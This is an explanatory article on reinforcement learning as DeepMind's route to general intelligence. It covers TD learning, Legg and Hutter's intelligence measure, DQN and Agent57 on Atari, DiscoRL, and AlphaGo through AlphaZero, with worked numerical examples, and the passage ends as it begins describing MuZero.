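# Reward-maximising agents as Google DeepMind's research vision of general intelligence, and the claim that AGI will be a tool

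## How a reinforcement learning agent works

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 as DeepMind, and it became known for its agents, which are systems that repeatedly observe their surroundings, choose actions, and learn by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as they can. One learned to play Atari video games from the score, and another, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. This method is called reinforcement learning (RL). Several of the laboratory's researchers have argued that it could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis, the chief executive, defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Yet Hassabis publicly calls AI a tool. In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a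 published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he calls it potentially the ultimate tool for advancing knowledge. A tool such as a hammer has no goal, but an RL agent has one and works out for itself how to reach it. Whether such an agent can also be a tool depends on what an agent is.

### The agent and its environment

The standard account is the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and everything else is the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and selects an action. One step later it receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. For example, an agent might control a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical. It reads the temperature sensors, sets a target temperature and a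 stirring rate, and receives the rate of chemical production as its reward. The same scheme describes a robot arm that receives a reward of +1 for each object it places correctly.

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of the environment, and so is the calculation of the reward, even if it happens inside the robot. Legg and Marcus Hutter explain in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if the agent had complete control over its reward instead, it could simply give itself the maximum for ever, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

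A reward specifies what the designer wants the agent to achieve, and the agent works out how. For a chess program, Sutton and Barto recommend a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. They advise against rewarding captures, because the program might then find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game. To get a robot out of a maze quickly, a designer can give it a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside. The conjecture that rewards can express every goal is called the reward hypothesis.

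### Return, policy and value

The agent's aim is the total of its future rewards, the return, and not the next reward alone. Some tasks, such as a game of chess, break into episodes with a clear end, and there a plain sum will do. A task that never ends is more awkward, since a reward of 1 at every step would add up to infinity. The usual remedy is to discount, so that later rewards count for less:

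Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent maximises only the next reward. As γ approaches 1, it gives more weight to later rewards. Legg and Hutter calculate that with γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away is worth about 0.42 now, and the same reward a hundred steps away about 0.004. In practice such an agent plans about 20 steps ahead.

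The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions: for each state, it gives the probability of each possible action. Because both the policy and the environment may involve chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen. The value function records that average for each state:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s] = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … | Sₜ = s]

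The value v(s) is the expected discounted total reward if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy from there. A state that gives no immediate reward can still have a high value because it leads to later rewards.

The agent has to learn these values from experience. It could wait until an episode ends, add up what it earned and adjust its estimates then. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is quicker. It relies on the fact that the return from one state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. After every single step, therefore, the agent can compare its old estimate with a slightly better informed one and move part of the way towards it:

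V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

V is the current estimate of the value function. The term in brackets is the TD error, the difference between the agent's current estimate and a new estimate made after the next step. The step size α (alpha) sets how much of that difference each update corrects.

Three states are enough to show the effect. An agent starts at a fork. It can pick up a coin worth 1, which ends the episode, or it can walk on, for no reward, into a corridor. The corridor leads, again for no reward, to a vault, and opening the vault pays 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 the vault has a value of 10, the corridor 9, and walking on at the fork 8.1, so the agent ought to leave the coin alone. (With γ = 0.3, walking on would be worth only 0.9, and the coin would be the right choice.)

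At the outset the agent knows none of this. Suppose it has taken the coin often enough to rate it at 1, its other estimates stand at 0, and α is 0.5. At the fork, where it has a choice, it keeps a separate estimate for each action and applies the same update. It now walks on in four episodes running:

| After episode | Walking on at the fork | Corridor | Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
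| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| In the long run | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In the first episode, only the vault's estimate changes, rising by half of the surprise of 10, to 5. In the second, the agent steps from the corridor into the vault, so the corridor's target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and its estimate rises halfway there, to 2.25. In the third, the estimate for walking on at the fork rises to half of 0.9 × 2.25, or about 1.01, which is just above the value of the coin. From then on, an agent that picks the action with the higher estimate walks past the coin, even though walking on from the fork has never brought an immediate reward.

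The example leaves out exploration. An agent that always took the action it rated highest would never have found the vault, because the coin looked better at first. It must sometimes take actions that look worse, and the simplest learner Legg and Hutter describe does this by acting at random one time in ten. A table of estimates also won't work for large problems, which have too many states to list. The agent then needs a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, that estimates values for states it has never encountered.

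### Learning without an answer key

Most machine learning works differently. In supervised learning, a person supplies examples with the correct answer attached, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and the system adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. A supervised learner at the fork would need someone to tell it "walk on". An RL agent gets only a reward that measures how good its action was, not whether another would have been better, and the reward may arrive long after the choice that earned it. But the agent can learn without a teacher who knows the answer. The DeepMind researcher Doina Precup makes this point in her lecture *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI*, where she calls RL "a very natural formulation of learning for intelligence".

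A large language model (LLM) begins its training by predicting human text. It reads a passage, guesses the next word or fragment of a word, and adjusts itself according to what the writer put. This resembles supervised learning, but nobody has to write the labels because they come from the text itself. The model's guesses do not change the rest of the passage. If it were trained on a million accounts of people standing at the fork, and most of them took the coin, it would learn to predict that people take the coin.

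Hassabis was surprised that text prediction let a system learn language from the internet without acting in the world, either through a robot or in a simulation. In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) wrote up, he called this probably the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years. Part of his explanation involves RL. Developers refine these models with feedback from human testers, and some of the testers' grounding in the real world reaches the model through their yes-or-no answers.

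### Why it looked like a theory of intelligence

Hassabis's pitch to investors in 2010 was "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". He told a Stanford audience that solving intelligence meant building AGI and, ideally, understanding the nature of intelligence on the way. He had studied neuroscience partly to find ideas for algorithms in the brain. RL was an unusual choice at the time, since researchers mostly used it on toy problems such as small grid worlds. But DeepMind wanted one learning system that could apply to almost anything, and RL needs only a score to maximise. Games provided clear scores and unlimited practice.

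Legg had arrived at the same framework from theory. An experimenter cannot explain a task to a rat in words, so psychologists reward it with food when it does the right thing. Legg and Hutter reason that a test for machines faces the same problem, because a machine may not understand language. A reward channel removes the need for language. The agent always seeks more reward, so in a narrow sense its goal never changes, but the experimenter can give that reward for winning a game or solving a puzzle, and the agent must then learn to do that.

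The idea that intelligence involves achieving goals is much older than DeepMind. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind researchers, begins its technical part with that definition and presents RL as the way to formalise it. On this view, each choice of reward and environment poses a different problem and so calls for a different form of intelligence. McCarthy himself was more cautious. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) gives the definition, then asks whether there is a solid one that does not depend on human intelligence, and answers "Not yet". He also denied that intelligence is a single thing, and thought of it as a collection of mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood.

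### Legg and Hutter's measure

*Universal Intelligence* carries a date one month later than McCarthy's revised text, and it offers the kind of definition he thought was missing. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into an equation:

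Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbol π stands for the agent, which can be any rule that picks the next action based on the history so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter don't use a discount rate, because any fixed rate implies a horizon, and some task will always need a longer one (looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess). Instead, they allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

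E is the set of all such environments that are computable, meaning that a program could calculate the probability of each next observation and reward. It includes both games of chance and deterministic games. Because the set is infinite, the environments cannot all have equal weight. An environment's weight depends on K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

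The justification for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, yet Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same numbers and continues with 58. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer. A measure that gives simple environments more weight likewise favours agents that expect the simple pattern.

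Some of the resulting rankings are easy to accept. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. An agent that looks two steps ahead does better still, as in the paper's example of a playground slide. The agent gets a small reward for sitting at the bottom, none for climbing, and sixteen times the small reward for sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to climb. AIXI, an idealised agent from Hutter's earlier work, scores highest. It weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

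Nobody can build AIXI, and nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a large random sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time. Legg kept working on the problem after cofounding DeepMind. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness argue that researchers who want to build general intelligence will have no reliable way to measure progress without a more precise definition of intelligence.

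The weighting is the part most open to criticism. Program length depends on the programming language, or strictly on the reference machine that runs the program, and Legg and Hutter conceded that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be small for capable agents but had found no elegant way to remove it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This disagreement is serious because, without some such weighting, the sum over infinitely many environments would not rank agents.

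Other critics told Legg and Hutter that they had done little more than describe reinforcement learning. The two replied that their argument tied the equation to accepted ideas of intelligence, but conceded that the equation follows fairly directly for anyone who already regards RL as the most general way to describe AI. This matters for DeepMind's larger project because, if intelligence means earning reward across many environments, a perfect reward-maximiser is intelligent by definition. The equation is then no evidence that training an agent on reward will produce language, planning or anything else people ordinarily call intelligence.

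Υ also ignores how much memory and computation a machine needs. A huge table of ready-made answers would score as well as an elegant algorithm with the same behaviour, which Legg and Hutter accept because they care only about how well the machine performs. Silver and colleagues instead give their agent finite memory and require it to act in real time, so a lion could attack while the agent is still computing whether to run away.

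## Learning Atari games from the score

Legg and Hutter had suggested testing agents on a large sample of environments, and old video games were a practical way to do this. The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, had hundreds of games, most of which keep a score that can serve as a reward. In 2013 Marc Bellemare and three co-authors published the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play them. According to *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), Bellemare's team thought the games were a good test of general competence because they vary widely, resemble problems an agent might meet in practice, and were made by independent designers, so researchers could not tailor them to their own methods.

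The same year, a DeepMind team that included David Silver built an agent that learned seven of these games from the screen image and the score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) called it a deep Q-network (DQN). Most RL research at the time avoided neural networks. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, had used one to reach a superhuman level two decades earlier, but early attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Theorists had also shown that a neural network's value estimates could grow without limit when it learned by RL.

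### From pixels to joystick moves

The Q in the name stands for the action value, Q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. DQN's network takes in the screen and outputs an estimate of this value for each available joystick action, between 4 and 18 of them in each of the seven games. The agent plays by picking the action with the highest estimate.

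A raw Atari frame measures 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues converted it to greyscale, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the network receives the last four together. Two layers of filters pick out visual patterns, another layer of 256 units combines them, and the output layer gives the action values. The researchers supplied no description of balls, paddles or enemies. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, calls this end-to-end learning because the network goes from pixels to joystick actions without hand-made features.

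Training minimises a loss function, a measure of how wrong the network's estimates are:

L(θ) = E[(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²]

θ stands for the network's weights, r is the reward that followed action a, and s′ is the next situation. The expression in brackets is the TD error from the fork-and-vault example, now with action values. Its first two terms form the target, in which the max selects the best next action. The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights used to compute the target.

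### Replay and the target network

Successive frames of a game look almost the same, but neural networks learn best from varied examples. The agent's behaviour further limits the variety. When it estimates that moving left is best, nearly all its new data comes from the left side of the screen. If that estimate then changes to moving right, the data shifts too, and the network can get stuck or diverge. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the last million frames of play in a memory and trained the network on random batches of 32 moments from it. This technique, called experience replay, mixes old and new behaviour and lets the agent learn from the same moment many times.

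The other difficulty is that the network produces its own targets. Suppose its estimate for one frame is 5 and the target is 6. An update raises the estimate to 6, but the next frame looks so similar that its value also rises by about 1, which moves the target to nearly 7. The estimates can keep rising this way without the agent ever earning a point. The 2013 agent had no separate safeguard against this. The team's 2015 *Nature* paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, added a target network, a frozen copy of the weights (θ⁻ in the formula) that the program refreshes only at intervals, so the targets stay fixed between refreshes.

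In the *Nature* paper's tests on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the full agent scored about 317. It scored about 241 without the target network, 10 without replay and 3 without either. Replay therefore seems to have mattered more than the target network, at least on this game. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* also reports that performance deteriorated severely without replay.

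Even with a frozen copy, the network's estimates are noisy, and taking the maximum over them tends to select one that is too high. A variant called Double DQN reduces this problem by choosing the next action with one set of weights and valuing it with the other. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimates its returns in all but one of the Atari games. The paper's own version reduced the overestimation in 42 of 57 games and scored 31% higher on a standard average.

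### The scores

Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with random play and with an expert human player, using the human's median score after about two hours of play on each game. The last column of the table uses a scale on which random play is 0% and the human score is 100%. This scale later became the standard way to report Atari results.

| Game | Random | DQN (2013) | Human | DQN relative to human |
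|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the human on three games, all of which reward quick reactions. Mnih and colleagues attributed its poor results on the last three to their need for long-term strategies. During these tests the agent made a random move 5% of the time, so it could not succeed by memorising one exact sequence of moves.

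The 2015 paper extended the test to 49 games. DQN trained on each for about 38 days of game time and reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 games.

DQN was general in a limited sense. One algorithm, with one architecture and one group of settings, learned all 49 games, but the researchers retrained the network from scratch for each. The network trained on Breakout could not play Pong, and none of what it had learned about bouncing balls was used to train the Pong network. A person starts a new game already knowing what ladders and keys are for. Legg and Hutter's measure would not lower DQN's score for this lack of transfer, because it scores an agent separately in each environment and adds nothing for carrying knowledge from one to another.

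The settings also involved some human judgement. In 2013 the agent chose a new action on every fourth frame, except in Space Invaders, where it chose on every third because the blinking lasers would otherwise have been invisible to it. Because the size of scores varies widely between games, the researchers also changed the reward during training, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. An agent trained this way cannot tell a gain of 10 points from one of 1,000. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) removed this clipping and automatically rescaled the learning targets instead. Training on the true score in this way raised the agent's result on Centipede from about 5,400 to 49,000 but lowered it on Battle Zone from 31,700 to 8,200.

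### Montezuma's Revenge

On some games DQN learned almost nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports a test that started each game from a point in a human's play and gave the agent 30 minutes to play. On Montezuma's Revenge, random play scored 25, DQN 50 and a human 4,182, so DQN's improvement over random play was 0.6% of the human's. On Private Eye, DQN scored slightly lower than random play.

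In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground temple. The first points come from a key, and to reach it the explorer has to climb down ladders, cross a rope and jump over a rolling skull. The player loses a life after a mistake. The reward is sparse, meaning that nearly every action earns nothing.

DQN explored by making random moves. All its moves were random at first, and the share fell to one in ten over the first million frames. If reaching the key took just 20 correct choices in a row from 18 joystick actions, random play would succeed about once in 10²⁵ attempts. The real odds are better because many routes lead to the key, but Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that such games can require hundreds of actions before the first reward. Until the agent finds the key, every reward it receives is 0, so its targets contain no information about which way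 to go, as with the agent at the fork that has never opened the vault.

One remedy is to let a person do the exploring. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started their agent from positions that human players had reached, and its scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye improved substantially. But this reintroduces human data, and it only works for games people can already play.

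### Agent57 and a reward for novelty

DeepMind's answer was to give the agent a second reward for seeing something new. Agent57 (2020) builds on an earlier agent, Never Give Up, which calculates this bonus in two parts. It first compares the current screen with a memory of the current episode, so that going back and forth in one room soon stops paying. It then multiplies the result by up to five if the screen is also unlike what the agent has met over its whole training. The agent learns from the sum:

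total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

A policy with a large β explores more, while one with β = 0 is trained only on the game's score. Agent57 trains 32 policies at once, each with its own β and discount rate γ.

The two rewards can conflict. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues show this with a room of 15 by 15 squares that is empty except for one coin. Taking the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the policy that weights novelty most heavily does best by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square. When one network estimated the values of both rewards, a large novelty bonus stopped even the policy with β = 0 from learning to take the coin. Agent57 uses a separate network for each reward. On Surround, a game in which the player traps a rival snake, this change raised the score from the level of random play to nearly the best possible.

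In Skiing, the player goes downhill through gates and receives a reward only at the bottom, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 decisions away counts for about 0.00004 of its full value, so the agent has almost no incentive to go through the first gates. With γ = 0.9999, it counts for about 0.9. An earlier DeepMind agent beat the human score on Skiing with this higher γ but became unstable when the researchers used it on every game. Agent57 instead has a controller that tries out the 32 policies and favours whichever has recently scored the most points. In several games, it begins with exploratory policies that give little weight to distant rewards and later moves to policies that give them more.

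Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard set. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead, had a higher average score but beat the benchmark on only 51. Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. As with DQN, the researchers trained Agent57 separately on each game.

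Later work reduced the amount of training needed. MEME, a successor to Agent57 from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), scored about 41,000 on Alien after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had reached only about 3,100 after a billion. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human benchmark may understate what people can do, and that all the algorithms of the time were far from perfect play on some games.

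### A learning rule found by machine

People had written the learning rules for all these agents, including the temporal-difference update. In 2025 Silver's group at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL, a learning rule found by a computer, in *Nature*. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain the method on the project's web page, *disco rl*.

A second neural network, the meta-network, replaces the written rule. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, calls it a teacher. It takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. At the start, the meta-network's weights are random, so its targets are useless.

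A large population of agents trains under this one meta-network, each in its own environment, and the system estimates how well they perform after their updates. Because it can trace the calculations in each update backwards, the system can work out how a small change to each weight of the meta-network would have affected the agents' later reward. It uses this information, called the meta-gradient, to change the weights in the direction that would have raised the reward. Each agent is replaced with a new one after between 20 million and 200 million steps, so the rule has to work for beginners as well as experienced players.

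The agents also make predictions that the researchers gave no set meaning. By the end, some of them anticipated large rewards and how random the agent's choices would soon become.

The group's earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), found a rule in simple settings such as grid worlds, and it carried over to Atari. DiscoRL used much harder environments. One version, Disco57, came from the 57 Atari games and beat every earlier published rule on them. Because the search had used those same games, ProcGen (a suite of games with randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds) are a better test. The researchers then added both suites to the search to produce Disco103, and tested the two versions on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). Across these benchmarks,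 DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best hand-designed methods. In *AI that develops its own algorithms*, a commentary on the work, Lehman (2025) points out that performance rose with the number of distinct training environments.

Results from outside tests are more mixed. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN by training small agents for 4 million steps on six games. Disco103 did better on Q*bert and Seaquest and worse on the other four. The agents read the console's memory instead of the screen and had far less experience than those in the original DiscoRL experiments, so these results mainly apply to small training budgets.

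Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on tasks where a partner learns at the same time, which the original search did not include. In one short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the partner's learning hid a decline in the Disco103 agent. The agent did slightly worse than before training when paired with its original, untrained partner. But in a cooking game, Disco103 agents did much better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with a standard hand-designed method, scoring 9.96 against 2.99.

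People still designed much of DiscoRL. They chose the agents' network architecture, the inputs and outputs of the meta-network, and the procedure that improved it. They fixed the meaning of some predictions, such as the value of an action. They also set the goal of the search, which was to find a rule that made agents collect more reward. Other people had written the 103 games and decided what scored points.

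Gaspard also tried to replace the games, using 16 environments whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, including six designed by people, though DQN scored higher on each of those six.

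## Learning board games without human examples

Many Atari games reward quick reactions, but Go requires a player to look far ahead. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The only reward comes at the end, when one player has won. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many to search, and nobody had written good rules for judging a position.

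DeepMind built a series of programs for Go, and each needed less from people than the one before. AlphaGo (2016) learned from expert games and then from self-play, or playing against versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without the expert games. AlphaZero (2017) dropped the features specific to Go and also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). MuZero (2019) planned its moves without using the rules.

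### AlphaGo and move 37

AlphaGo had two neural networks. The policy network proposed moves, and the value network estimated who would win. The team first trained the policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server (Silver, 2016, *Nature*), then refined it by reinforcement learning. The value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a search through possible sequences of moves.

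In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a match. According to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui*, no Go professional had lost such a match to a computer before. A later version, which had trained for several months and ran on 48 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

The best-known moment of the Lee match is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. He presents the move as proof that the system could find new strategies instead of only mimicking experts.

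This move became the standard example of knowledge beyond human data because a program that only imitated experts would have little reason to play a move they considered wrong. AlphaGo could play it because its search can choose a move that the policy network rates as unlikely if that move leads to good positions. But the example is limited, since it is a single move and the program had started by learning from human games. Hassabis calls it only a glimpse of creativity, and says true invention would mean inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go.

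### Dropping the expert games

AlphaGo Zero gives better evidence, because it was trained without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that for some problems human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Another worry was that a system trained on expert data could not become much better than the experts.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups can survive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. Surprisingly, it understood ladders, chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, only much later in training, although human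 beginners learn them early.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero, running on a single machine with 4 TPUs, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Learning without human games accounts for only part of that margin, because the network had also changed. In a separate test, a newer network design added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

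The researchers also made a more informative comparison by training a network of the same design to predict expert moves, which it did correctly 60.4% of the time. The self-taught network was worse at predicting what experts would play, but it beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. However, this compares self-play only with pure imitation, and the original AlphaGo had combined the two.

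The other comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-made features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat it 89–11. The match shows that a program could reach this level without human games, but not how much those games helped or hurt, because the two programs differed in several ways.

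### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero uses nearly the same method in a more general form. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes in a position s and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s; θ)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is the expected result for the player whose turn it is, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. θ is again the network's weights. In RL terms, p is a policy and v is a value function.

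The network's first impression is not very strong on its own. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move, against 5,185 with search. AlphaZero therefore runs a Monte Carlo tree search before every move. The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move a in each position s, it keeps three numbers:

- N(s, a), how many times the search has tried the move
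- Q(s, a), the average value of the positions the move has led to
- P(s, a), the probability the network gave the move

A single pass through the tree is called a simulation. It starts at the current position and keeps choosing the move with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

where the sum counts all visits so far to every move b in that position. The simulation stops when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position, and the program adds the result to the averages of all the moves on the path, reversing its sign for the opponent's moves.

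The first term, Q, favours moves that have led to good results in the search. The second favours moves that have a high probability under the network and few visits so far. The constant c sets the balance between them.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, c is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations, so the square root is 4:

| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
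| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The network rates A highest, but the next simulation tries C. Say it reaches a new position worth 0.6 to the player. C's average rises to 0.40, the mean of 0.2 and 0.6, and its count rises to 2. C now has the highest total by a wide margin, so the next simulation tries it again. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move. If the three averages stayed at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, A would end up with about 55 visits, B with about 32 and C with about 713. In a match, AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so it would play C. The search can therefore select a move that the network rated at only 10%, which is how a surprise like move 37 can happen.

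### How the search trains the network

The program also uses the visit counts to train the network. Dividing them by 800 gives new probabilities, π, of about 0.07, 0.04 and 0.89. In training games the program picks its move at random with these probabilities, which adds variety. It also adds some random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it occasionally tries moves to which the network gives a low probability.

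When the game ends, the program knows the result, z. It then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result with the real one. If the network gave the position a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term compares the network's probabilities with those from the search. In the example it is about 2.13, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.42 if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. The last term is a small penalty on large weights, which keeps the network from fitting its training games too closely.

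The network thus learns to pick, in a single evaluation, the moves that the search needed 800 simulations to find. The next search uses this improved network and finds even better moves. The result of each game also checks the network's evaluations independently of the search, because positions that the network overrates tend to end in losses. But the program plays against itself, so the games expose only the mistakes that it can exploit.

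### Results in chess, shogi and Go

AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero didn't use it. Nearly all of AlphaZero's settings were the same for the three games. People still supplied the rules and a way of encoding each board, and they trained a separate network for each game, as with DQN.

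In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each game:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Self-play games | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | – | 40 | 21 million | 34 hours |

The short training times depended on a lot of hardware. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero needed 4 TPUs to play a match.

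Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) followed these preliminary results with a fuller evaluation in *AlphaZero*. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest, according to Scientific American. It beat Elmo in 91% of games and the earlier Go program in 61%. Training for Go took 13 days, much longer than before, according to The Next Web (2018).

Stockfish and Elmo relied on evaluation rules that experts had refined over many years. They also searched far more positions than AlphaZero. In chess, Stockfish examined about 70 million a second and AlphaZero about 80,000. Hassabis told VentureBeat that a human grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 per decision. AlphaZero made up for searching fewer positions than Stockfish by concentrating on promising moves. Its search also averages many evaluations, so errors in the network's estimates tend to cancel out.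 A conventional chess search looks for the best reply at every step, so one badly wrong estimate can determine which move it chooses.

Before AlphaZero, the strongest program for each board game was specialised for that game. According to *Learning to Play*, AlphaZero was the first to show that a program could be both general and strong. It also discovered all 12 of the most popular human chess openings without records of human games, which shows that human players had already found much of value.

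### What MuZero's model predicts

AlphaZero still needed the rules during its search, when a simulator gave it the exact position that would follow each move it considered. Most practical problems have no such simulator. For example, nobody can write down the rules for a robot's surroundings. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the simulator with a world model, a network that learns to predict what follows from an action.

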